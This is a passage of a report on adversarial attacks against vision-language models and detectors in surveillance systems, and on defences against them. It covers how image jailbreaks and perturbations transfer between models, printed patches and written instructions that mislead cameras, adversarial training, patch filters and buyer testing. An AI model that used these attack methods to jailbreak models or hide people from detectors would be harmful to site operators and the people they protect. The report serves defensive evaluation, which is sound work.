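Zhang and colleagues' *Grounding-Driven Attack*, which also compared the image regions that matter to CLIP and LLaVA, tested an attack meant only to make descriptions wrong. With three CLIP encoders as surrogates, the attack succeeded on 80% of images with GPT-4o, 67% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 82% with GPT-5.4. A simpler version with one surrogate had success rates of only 39% to 55% on three open models.

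GPT-5.4 was no safer than the older GPT-4o in that test, but *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that newer models resisted better. The same attack succeeded about 69% of the time on two small GPT-4.1 models, and 33% and 47% of the time on two small GPT-5 models. These rates are weak evidence about surveillance systems, because the attack also altered the text that came with each image, and in a surveillance system the operator writes that text. Together, the two tests suggest that a model's release date is a poor guide to how well it will resist an attack.

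### Attacks that stay where they were made

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known negative result. An image jailbreak is a picture computed to make a generative model give harmful help that it would otherwise refuse. In experiments with more than 40 open models, these pictures always succeeded on the model they were made for but hardly ever on another, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model. A picture computed on eight models at once worked on all eight but on no others.

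The exceptions were near-copies of the attacked model. When two models started from identical weights and one received some extra training data, a picture made to attack the first raised the second's score for harmful help from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model. Longer training reduced the effect, so that a picture made on a model after one pass through its training data did little to the same model after three passes. However, pictures made by attacking eight near-copies together worked well on most of the other near-copies.

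Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out transferable attacks, and later results on commercial models show that such attacks exist. This raises the question of why the images in Schaeffer's study failed to transfer when others succeed.

Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation based on how a model represents information internally. Suppose a model's answer is w · φ, where φ is the internal representation of the input and w is a set of weights that turns it into an answer. A second model could store the same information in rotated form, with its own weights rotated to match, and give exactly the same answers. Any change to the input then affects both models equally. A change made directly to the internal representation does not, because the same change points in a different direction relative to the second model's weights. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the average size of its effect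 on the second model, as a share of its effect on the first, is about

√(2 / (πH))

With 1,000 dimensions, that is 2.5%, and half the time the effect goes the wrong way.

According to Gupta and colleagues, a picture acts on the language model more like an internal change, because it reaches the model only through the connecting layer. They compared different models' embeddings of ordinary images after that layer and found no two models with similar ones. A picture that steers one language model through its own connecting layer would therefore do little to steer another. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, so the formula illustrates the idea and shouldn't be used to predict a rate.

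They also found that thirteen tuned versions of one language model had very similar internal representations, with average cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models from different developers. Attacks on the internal values of one version consistently worked on others, which agrees with the evidence that tuning leaves many weaknesses in place.

The attacks on commercial models probably avoid the obstacle because they target the encoders. If several encoders represent an altered photograph as a butterfly, an unfamiliar encoder may do so too, and its connecting layer is trained to pass on what the encoder represents. This can still fail because different encoders rely on different parts of an image. Zhang and colleagues compared the fifth of the image that mattered most to a SigLIP encoder with the fifth that mattered most to each of two CLIP encoders. The overlaps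 were 0.156 and 0.095, compared with about 0.11 expected by chance.

Success also depends heavily on the attacker's goal. On Claude 3.5, *SGHA-Attack* (2026) caused some error in 67% of cases but produced the attacker's chosen description in only 26%. A jailbreak is harder still because the model has to give a long, specific answer. Someone evading a camera needs only an error that helps them avoid detection, so the failed jailbreaks are weaker evidence of safety than they first appear. Not every error helps, though, since a model that mistakes a burglar's coat for a curtain may still report a person at the window.

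### Whether a patch carries over

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns perturbations spread over the whole image, but Huang and colleagues also computed a patch version of their attack. Its average success rate in labelling was 50% with a pool of 16 encoders, 56% with 32 and 96% with 64. The researchers also relaxed the penalty on the patch's size each time the pool grew, so the last jump may not be due to the larger pool alone. Without a blank patch of the same size for comparison, it's impossible to say how much of the 96% came from the pattern.

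The evidence on detectors is thinner. Liang and colleagues didn't test whether attacks transfer between their eleven models, but the shirt patterns made to fool older detectors had little effect on any of them, so a pattern can evidently lose its effect when the detector changes.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many patches work poorly because they disrupt only one step of detection. A detector scores candidate boxes, adjusts their edges and then removes duplicates, so the other steps can compensate when one is disrupted. Yan and colleagues designed a patch to disrupt all three, and report higher success on several pedestrian detectors than earlier methods achieved. However, they assume the attacker can observe the detector's output, which a passer-by can't do.

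### From image files to real cameras

A whole-image perturbation changes pixels throughout a stored image, including the background. A person in front of a camera controls only how their own body and belongings look. If they fill half of a crop and a printed jacket covers a third of them, the jacket covers a sixth of the crop. They also don't know where the detector will place the crop's edges, so they can't line up a pattern with the pixels the encoder will receive. The faint changes in these studies would also have to survive the camera's exposure, compression and resizing.

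An attacker would need access to the camera, the network or the recording server to add such a perturbation. Somebody with that access could usually switch the camera off or replace the video, which is easier and works on every vendor's product. With one fixed pattern, like the one Huang and colleagues used, the attacker doesn't have to compute a new perturbation for each frame but still has to edit the frames.

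The physical evidence is much stronger for attacks that use written words. The handwritten notes in the SCAM photographs were on real paper, and other researchers photographed printed instructions with smart glasses and a small vehicle's camera. Each study tried similar text on several models, so it tested physical conditions and transfer between models together. These attacks are limited by how legible the text is in the camera image.

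Yan and colleagues describe earlier work with printed patches, including handheld cardboard patches and T-shirt patterns designed to allow for creases. They judge many existing methods unstable in real conditions, and their own experiments included physical tests.

Some studies simulate some of the conditions a printed patch would face. Liang and colleagues varied the rotation and brightness of their patches while computing them, and restricted them to printable colours, but never printed one. Simulation can make a patch more likely to work once printed, but confirming that it works requires testing a printed copy. The patch by Huang and colleagues and the attacks on commercial models exist only as image files.

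A patch that works across vendors has to pass both tests at once, and the losses multiply. Suppose a patch fools the model it was made for in 80% of image files, carries over to another vendor's detector in 40% of those cases, and still works after printing and filming in half of the remainder. The overall rate is

0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16

These numbers are invented, but they show why strong results on transfer and strong results with printed objects don't establish that a printed object will transfer well. A convincing test would have someone carry the same printed object past cameras from several vendors, each running its vendor's own analytics, and repeat each walk with a blank sheet of the same size.

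### Which model raises the alert

An attack can completely fool a model without stopping an alarm if that model has no part in raising it. In search products such as those of Axis and Verkada, a detector finds the person before the encoder receives the cropped image. An alert for "person in the yard after midnight" may come from that detector and a simple rule. If the encoder then misrepresents the crop, a later search for a red backpack may fail, but the guard will already have received the alert.

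In a live detector that takes its instructions from text, the vision-language model itself decides whether to raise an alert. AxxonSoft describes a product that compares live video with a description such as "person climbing a fence". If an attack weakens the match enough, that alert never fires. The company expects such models to work alongside motion detection, object tracking and access control rather than replace them, so a site may have another alarm that doesn't depend on the same model. But the site may also have switched off its older rules because they produced too many false alarms.

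Part of the difference comes from settings, which an attacker can't see from the street. Two customers of the same vendor can face different risks if one uses text-defined alerts as an extra and the other relies on them alone. They may also word their alerts differently, and an attack that pushes an embedding away from "person" won't necessarily push it away from "someone on the fence" by the same amount.

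An attack on a generative model that describes footage can corrupt its reports, but it can suppress another detector's alarms only if the model is able to dismiss them. If the model can only add a comment or change the priority, the alarm still reaches a person, perhaps further down the list.

The first-stage detector is therefore the most valuable target for someone who wants to go unnoticed. It is also the part vendors disclose least about. Most of the strong results on attack transfer concern encoders and generative models, which in many products run after the alarm.

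### How far the argument holds

| Premise | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| Vendors build on the same few public models | Partly. Several use public models, but few say which. |
| An attack on a public model also works on models derived from it | Well in image files, less well after heavy tuning. Untested on encoders that vendors have tuned for surveillance. |
| It also works on models of a different origin | Well for words and for many whole-image perturbations, though the effect varies a lot. Weakly for patches against detectors. |
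| It survives printing, distance, light, compression and cropping | Well for legible words at close range, and partly for patches. A whole-image perturbation can't meet this condition without access to the video. |
| The model it fools decides whether anyone gets an alert | Depends on the product. Often false for search, true for some text-defined alerts and for models that can dismiss alarms. |

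For misleading words, the argument holds without its first two premises, because products can read the same words without sharing a model. One sign could plausibly mislead products from several vendors at a doorbell or a reception desk. The likely damage is a wrong label, a poor search ranking or a false sentence in a report. A sign is much less likely to hide a person from a detector that detects only human shapes, and it may not be legible from across a car park.

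One printed patch might defeat several vendors' first-stage surveillance detectors, but the evidence for this is weak. Researchers have fooled detectors with printed patterns, and they have fooled unfamiliar encoders with patterns in image files. The weak evidence doesn't prove that a site is safe, because a new method can quickly overturn a reassuring number, as the results for Claude show.

Whole-image perturbations have the best evidence of transfer, but they are the least relevant to a person walking past a camera. They matter more where the attacker supplies the file, as when a police force or an insurer runs a vision-language model on videos sent in by the public. The published transfer rates apply much more directly there, because the video reaches the model without passing through the organization's own camera.

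## Defences in the model and around it

A vendor can train a model to be harder to fool, or filter out attacks before the image reaches it. A site can also arrange its alarms so that fooling one model isn't enough. Each measure stops only some attacks, so calling a product "robust" means little unless the vendor states which changes to the image it resists, how large those changes can be, and for which task.

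### What a robustness figure measures

For whole-image perturbations, researchers usually limit how far each pixel value may move. Values run from 0 to 255, so with a limit of 4, a pixel at 100 can take any value from 96 to 104. A model's robust accuracy is the share of images it gets right under every allowed change:

robust accuracy = share of images x for which f(x + δ) is correct for every δ in S

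Here f is the model, δ is a change to the image, and S is the set of allowed changes. Researchers can't try every change in S, so they run strong attacks and count the images that the model still gets right. This count can only overestimate the model's robustness, because a better attack might have fooled it on more images.

A model's score against faint changes to the whole image doesn't measure how well it resists adversarial patches, which make large changes in one area. The task also matters, because an encoder under attack can still label a crop correctly but rank it much lower in a search.

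### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss on images as they are. Adversarial training lowers its loss on the worst allowed version of each image:

minimum over θ of the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The training program first simulates an attack by searching for the image change that most increases the loss L, given the model's weights θ and the correct answer y. It then adjusts θ to lower L on the altered images. It repeats the search after each adjustment because the old changes may no longer be the worst ones for the new weights.

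Suppose one setting of the weights gives an average loss of 0.2 on ordinary images and 3.0 on the same images altered to raise the loss as much as possible, while another gives 0.4 and 0.9. Ordinary training would lead to the first setting, and adversarial training to the second. The second setting does slightly worse when nobody is attacking.

*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the repeated search often adds five to ten times the computation. Two earlier robust versions of CLIP, TeCoA and FARE, therefore started from OpenAI's finished model and were retrained briefly on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues instead trained an encoder, ΔCLIP, adversarially from the beginning on a large collection of web images. The table gives accuracy without an attack, then under attack with a limit of 4.

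| Images | OpenAI's CLIP | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6%, 0% | 74.9%, 42.5% | 70.8%, 35.4% | 74.8%, 60.0% |
| ObjectNet (household objects) | 71.7%, 0% | 39.6%, 13.1% | 43.9%, 9.7% | 63.3%, 42.9% |
| Car models | 79.4%, 0% | 37.8%, 8.5% | 63.8%, 12.7% | 91.7%, 88.0% |
| Satellite images | 61.4%, 0% | 22.5%, 6.5% | 18.2%, 11.1% | 37.8%, 5.0% |

TeCoA and FARE did reasonably well on ordinary ImageNet photographs but lost much of CLIP's ability elsewhere. That loss is a serious drawback in a product customers buy because it accepts any phrase. ΔCLIP kept more of this ability in all four tests but still scored well below OpenAI's model on satellite images. Surveillance crops differ from typical web photographs, so a vendor would have to measure the loss on its own footage.

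Some of ΔCLIP's advantage may come from its size and training data rather than from when its adversarial training began. Its encoder is larger than the others, and it learned from different images with partly machine-written captions. ΔCLIP also beat OpenAI's CLIP at finding photographs from captions, but Wang and colleagues do not report how well it does this under attack, which a surveillance vendor would need to know.

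The gains carried over to LLaVA, a generative model. An attack with changes limited to 4 cut its caption score from 121.7 to 4.4 with OpenAI's encoder, but only from 120.1 to 100.1 with ΔCLIP. Wang and colleagues then also trained the whole generative model adversarially, which helped most against larger changes. With a limit of 8, accuracy under attack on one set of questions rose from 41.1% to 52.4%, while accuracy without an attack fell from 74.8% to 69.5%.

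How well a model resists attack depends heavily on how large a perturbation the attacker is allowed. When the attacker tried to make the model output an exact sentence, every adversarially trained model resisted at a limit of 4. At a limit of 16, the attack succeeded on 3.3% of images with the best model and 65% with the worst. Some of the perturbations needed to fool the strongest models seemed to contain parts of the target sentence, so training against faint perturbations may leave readable text as one of the easier routes for an attacker.

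### Training against the wrong change

ΔCLIP's results all concern changes to the whole image. Huang and colleagues found that patches remained comparatively effective against adversarially tuned CLIP encoders. Training on one kind of change can even weaken a model against others. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), training on attacks based on JPEG compression reduced robustness to other attacks the most, while training on some other patterns helped against several kinds of attack.

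*PBCAT* found that training detectors on faint whole-image changes gives some protection against patches. Training on small patches alone generalised poorly to clothing covered in a pattern. Larger training patches made the results worse, perhaps because they hid too much of each object for the detector to learn from.

PBCAT trains the detector on images that combine a faint change over the whole image with small patches inside each object's box. It varies the patches' positions so that the detector can't learn to use them as a clue to where the box should be. The defence was tested on two kinds of clothing pattern, with attacks designed to beat it. The detector's average precision (AP), which summarises how many people it finds and how many of its boxes are right, was 60.2% on one and 56.4% on the other. The first figure was 29.7 points above the best earlier defence's, which is a large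 gain, but a detector with an AP of about 60% still makes many mistakes.

An attacker can also compute a new patch against the newly trained detector. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested this over five rounds in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*. In each round they trained a person detector on the existing patches, then made new patches against that detector. When they trained on only one new patch per round, fresh patches lowered AP by an average of 10 points more than plain grey ones, and later detectors did about as badly as earlier ones.

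Training on three patches per round helped, but it made the detectors less resistant to patches from earlier rounds. Keeping all the old patches in the training set solved that problem. Bayer and colleagues still conclude that adversarial training alone isn't enough, and warn that a detector trained on too many patched people may treat the patch as part of a person, which would cause false alarms.

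### Finding and removing patches

Another approach is to find the patch and cover or smooth it before the detector runs. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences on 11 detectors, using 94 patches and 94,000 images. Without a defence, the detectors' average AP for people was 30.7%. These are five of the nine defences in the main comparison:

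| Defence | How it finds the patch | Average AP | Worst AP | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Looks for areas unlike ordinary images | 76.5% | 55.8% | 0.07 s |
| PAD | Segments the image and picks out suspicious areas | 76.1% | 41.0% | 32 s |
| NAPGuard | Uses a detector trained on patches | 75.9% | 46.9% | 0.46 s |
| LGS | Smooths areas with abrupt pixel changes | 71.6% | 29.6% | 0.83 s |
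| SAC | Uses a network trained to outline patches | 60.9% | 20.6% | 0.04 s |

Some of the results behind the average are very poor, and these matter more if an attacker can choose the patch. Several methods are also too slow for live video. At ten frames a second, each frame must be processed in a tenth of a second, so only NutNet and SAC in this table would keep up without more hardware.

NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet did better at restoring the detection of people, so a vendor's figure for "patches detected" is a poor substitute for the share of people found. A filter can also remove people it mistakes for patches. PAD often did this in physical tests with printed patches, so several methods that had done worse than PAD on image files overtook it. A buyer should therefore test any such filter on ordinary, attack-free footage of people in patterned clothes.

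The physical tests used 30 patches and 540 frames from a phone. The attacks weakened with distance. The defences worked best in good light and worst when the patch faced the camera. Poor light may also cause problems because it adds noise to the picture. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), a patch lowered one image classifier's accuracy from 76% to 30%, and a patch with added noise lowered it to 3% or less. Some of the larger drop must come from the noise itself, which would cause errors even without a patch.

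Methods that had learned what patches look like did poorly on unfamiliar patterns. With SAC, the detector's AP was only 4.2% on one clothing pattern missing from SAC's training data. Retraining SAC on the study's much wider collection, which also lacked that pattern, raised the AP to 71.3%. With another method, Adyolo, it rose only from 18.3% to 22.4%. Most defences also failed against natural-looking patches, but these patches did less damage. Undefended detectors still had an AP above 70% against two attacks of this kind.

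An attacker who knows the defence can design a patch to evade it. Zheng and colleagues found that such patches easily defeated SAC, while PAD held up fairly well, partly because its complicated processing makes it hard to calculate what would fool it. A better attack method could overcome that difficulty.

Two of the 11 defences are certified, meaning they have a mathematical guarantee against patches up to a stated size and number. In a separate test with one patch per person, one detector had an AP of about 69% with these defences and 87% with NutNet. The guarantee is useful if its assumptions fit the site, but it doesn't cover larger patterns. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that large clothing patterns defeated nine defences, including adversarial training on whole-image changes.

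### A video detector trained under attack

Adversarial training is harder when each recording has only one label, which may indicate that the recording contains a crime but not when it happens. Many anomaly detectors learn from such labels by scoring each segment and using the highest score as the score for the whole video. If three segments score 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, the attack used in training affects only the last one, whereas a real attacker who can edit the file can alter all three.

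*FrameShield* avoids this problem by training in two stages. It first trains a detector normally and uses the detector's predictions as labels for individual video segments. Some of those labels are wrong, so it also creates artificial anomalies whose timing is known exactly, by distorting part of a normal video and moving the distortion from frame to frame. It then trains the whole detector adversarially on both the labelled segments and the artificial anomalies.

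The table compares the result with VAD-CLIP, a detector that uses CLIP, and with Holmes-VAU and LAVAD, which use generated descriptions. The scores are frame-level AUCs, so random guessing would give 50%.

| System | ShanghaiTech, normal | ShanghaiTech, attacked | UCF-Crime, normal | UCF-Crime, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-CLIP | 97.5% | 3.6% | 88.0% | 8.2% |
| Holmes-VAU | 95.6% | 16.0% | 88.9% | 14.2% |
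| LAVAD | 91.0% | 21.4% | 80.3% | 18.7% |
| FrameShield | 89.5% | 87.1% | 80.2% | 78.7% |

An AUC of 8.2% is far worse than guessing. It means the attack nearly reversed the ranking, so normal frames usually scored higher than abnormal ones. The two language-based systems got little protection from their ability to describe events in words, because the attack made them produce false descriptions, such as a car accident in a normal video.

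FrameShield's scores show protection only against very small changes, because the attack could move each pixel by at most half a level out of 255. Ordinary video files store whole levels, so rounding and compression would probably erase or disturb much of such a change. When the researchers trained with a limit of one level, using exact labels for every frame, the score on normal ShanghaiTech footage fell from 95.4% to 68.1%. The study didn't test patches.

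FrameShield is also worse at locating an anomaly within a video than its overall AUC suggests. On the abnormal UCF-Crime videos, its AUC was 60.1% without an attack and 53.4% under attack, which is close to guessing. It can often tell a suspicious recording from an ordinary one, but an investigator would still have to watch much of the recording to find the event.

The researchers also trained VAD-CLIP adversarially, but its score on attacked ShanghaiTech footage rose only to 15.4%. They attribute this partly to its frozen encoder, which can't adapt during training. A vendor that keeps a public encoder unchanged and trains only the layers after it may have the same problem.

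### Recognising an attacked image

A system could also leave its encoder unchanged and try to detect altered images. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares each image with 70 general phrases about subjects such as animals, vehicles and people. An attack meant to change one answer may also change how similar the image is to these phrases. The method checks whether related phrases still get similar scores, how far the pattern of scores departs from that of normal images, and how much it changes when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network then uses these checks to classify the image as normal or adversarial.

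On three datasets of small images, the AUC was above 90% in every standard test, including tests with types of attack that the network hadn't been trained on. When the attack was also designed to evade this check, the average fell to 79.3% on one dataset and 83.8% on another. The study didn't cover patches or surveillance video.

Even the checks with better results would be hard to use because real attacks are rare. In one test, the check caught about 93% of attacked images but also flagged 5% of normal ones. If a million crops included ten attacked ones, it would flag about nine of those and 50,000 normal crops. Such a check might help someone examine a few disputed images, but it would give a guard too many false warnings.

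Defenders can also use the sensitivity to shifts to correct the model's answer. An attacker computes a perturbation for one exact arrangement of pixels, so cropping or flipping the image can partly disrupt it. *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation* (Zhu et al., 2026) compares many altered views of an image, rather than a single embedding, with several phrasings of each label. The paper reports better accuracy under attack without retraining CLIP, but its tests covered classification rather than archive search. In an archive, storing 20 views of each crop would take 20 times the space.

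None of these methods replaces defences against readable text. Hufe and colleagues and Liu and colleagues suppress the encoder's ability to read text, and other researchers mask injected instructions. However, neither measure recovers the detection of a person whom a patch has hidden from the first-stage detector.

### An alarm the model can't cancel

Every defence in the model has gaps, so other ways of raising an alarm at the site also matter. An independent first-stage detector is still useful when the language-aware model misreads a cropped image, as long as only a person can close the detector's alerts.

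The first-stage detector needs a backup too. Simple motion detection reacts to changing pixels whether or not they look like a person, so a pattern designed to lower a "person" score shouldn't stop it. However, it also reacts to rain, headlights and branches. A useful compromise is to flag person-sized motion that crosses the yard when the detector reports no person, because this should be uncommon.

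Sensors other than cameras fail for different reasons than cameras do. A door contact still registers an opened door when the camera's model has failed, and a fence sensor responds to climbing whatever the climber is wearing. Wind or an animal may set it off, but printed words and computed patterns don't affect it. An infrared camera is less independent than it seems if the same kind of encoder interprets its images.

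A person can often catch what the model missed if they watch the video. A guard who reads only "a worker walks past the fence" cannot tell that the worker climbed over it. The alarm screen should therefore play the original clip, from before the alarm to after it, with the generated summary below it.

Staff should also review a random sample of the alarms that the model rated as false. If 1% of those alarms were real, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n would be

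1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1% of the model's dismissals are important events, a random sample of 50 dismissals would include one only about 39% of the time. Reaching 95% takes a sample of 299, so a short weekly check that finds none is weak evidence that the model dismisses nothing important.

### How much a second model helps

Suppose two models each miss 10% of intruders. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same intruder only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. In practice, darkness or distance is likely to affect both. With a miss rate p for each model and a correlation r between their misses, the share that both miss is

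p² + r × p × (1 − p)

At a correlation of 0.5, both models miss a person with probability 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%. When the first model misses someone, the second misses them too 55% of the time, so adding it still removes nearly half of the misses, but far fewer than if the two models' misses were independent.

The miss rate depends just as much on how the site combines the two models. The 5.5% applies when either model can raise the alarm. If both have to agree, the system misses anyone that either model misses, which is 10% + 10% − 5.5% = 14.5% of intruders. Using a second model to filter out false alarms therefore makes the system miss more intruders than either model would alone.

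Letting either model raise the alarm increases false alarms. If one produces 20 a day and the other 30, the guard may face up to 50. A site that responds by raising both thresholds could lose much of the detection it gained by using two models.

An attack that carries over between the models raises both p and r, so a correlation measured on ordinary nights is a poor guide to misses under attack. Two encoders trained on similar web data may be a poor pair even if different companies made them. A site can estimate the benefit by recording which staged intruders each model misses, with and without a test pattern, and counting those that both miss.

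### What a buyer should test

The test should first measure how often the system misses people under ordinary conditions. People walk through the site at known times, by day and night and at the distances that matter, and the tester records whether the system gave the right result for each visit, rather than for each frame. The tester also counts false alarms over the same period, at the same settings.

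Each job needs its own measure:

| Job | What to count |
|---|---|
| Live alerts | Events that raised an alert in time, and false alerts per day |
| Search | Known visits that appeared among the results an investigator would check, using a full archive |
| Descriptions | Events described correctly, left out or invented |
| Alarm triage | Real alarms that the model closed or moved far down the list |

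For patches, the tester repeats each walk with a plain sheet of the same size, because covering part of a person can lower detection even without an attack. When Bayer and colleagues put plain grey patches on about half of the people, their detector's AP fell from 0.59 to 0.52. They averaged the result over 11 shades, since a single shade might blend into the clothing or the background. They also placed patches away from people, which a site can copy by hanging the test pattern on an empty wall and checking for false detections.

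A small trial can easily mislead. Suppose the system misses 3 of 30 people with the plain sheet and 6 of 30 with the pattern. The miss rate has doubled, but a difference of three people could well be chance. With 30 and 60 misses out of 300, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Even thirty walks without a miss give limited reassurance, because a system that misses 9% of people would produce that result about 6% of the time.

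The tester should run every search and text-defined alert in several wordings, including ones that ordinary staff would type. "Person on ladder", "someone climbing a ladder" and "worker using a ladder" should find mostly the same events. The tester should give the worst result as much attention as the average, because the operator won't know in advance which wording will fail.

All of this needs repeating after every model update, including updates to the camera's detector and to any model that the vendor runs in the cloud. The contract should require notice of these updates. Replaying stored footage is an easy way to compare versions, but it skips the camera, so a few live walks are still necessary. An adversarial patch made against the old version may fail on the new one only because the model has changed, so a specialist would have to compute a new patch to find out whether the new version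 is any safer.

### High-security sites

Physical protection at nuclear facilities and other high-security sites normally separates detection from assessment. A sensor raises an alarm, and a trained person works out what caused it. A vision-language model could help that person by finding related footage or describing what to look for, but letting it close alarms would merge the two steps and allow one error to defeat both. The published tests are a weak basis for taking that risk, because Zheng and colleagues staged their physical tests with a phone and *FrameShield* used public video collections. Neither provides a miss rate for an intruder who has prepared for the defences of a guarded perimeter. Such a site would need its own trials, with testers who know how the system works and try to get past it. Its alarms should still reach the assessor if the model fails or is switched off.
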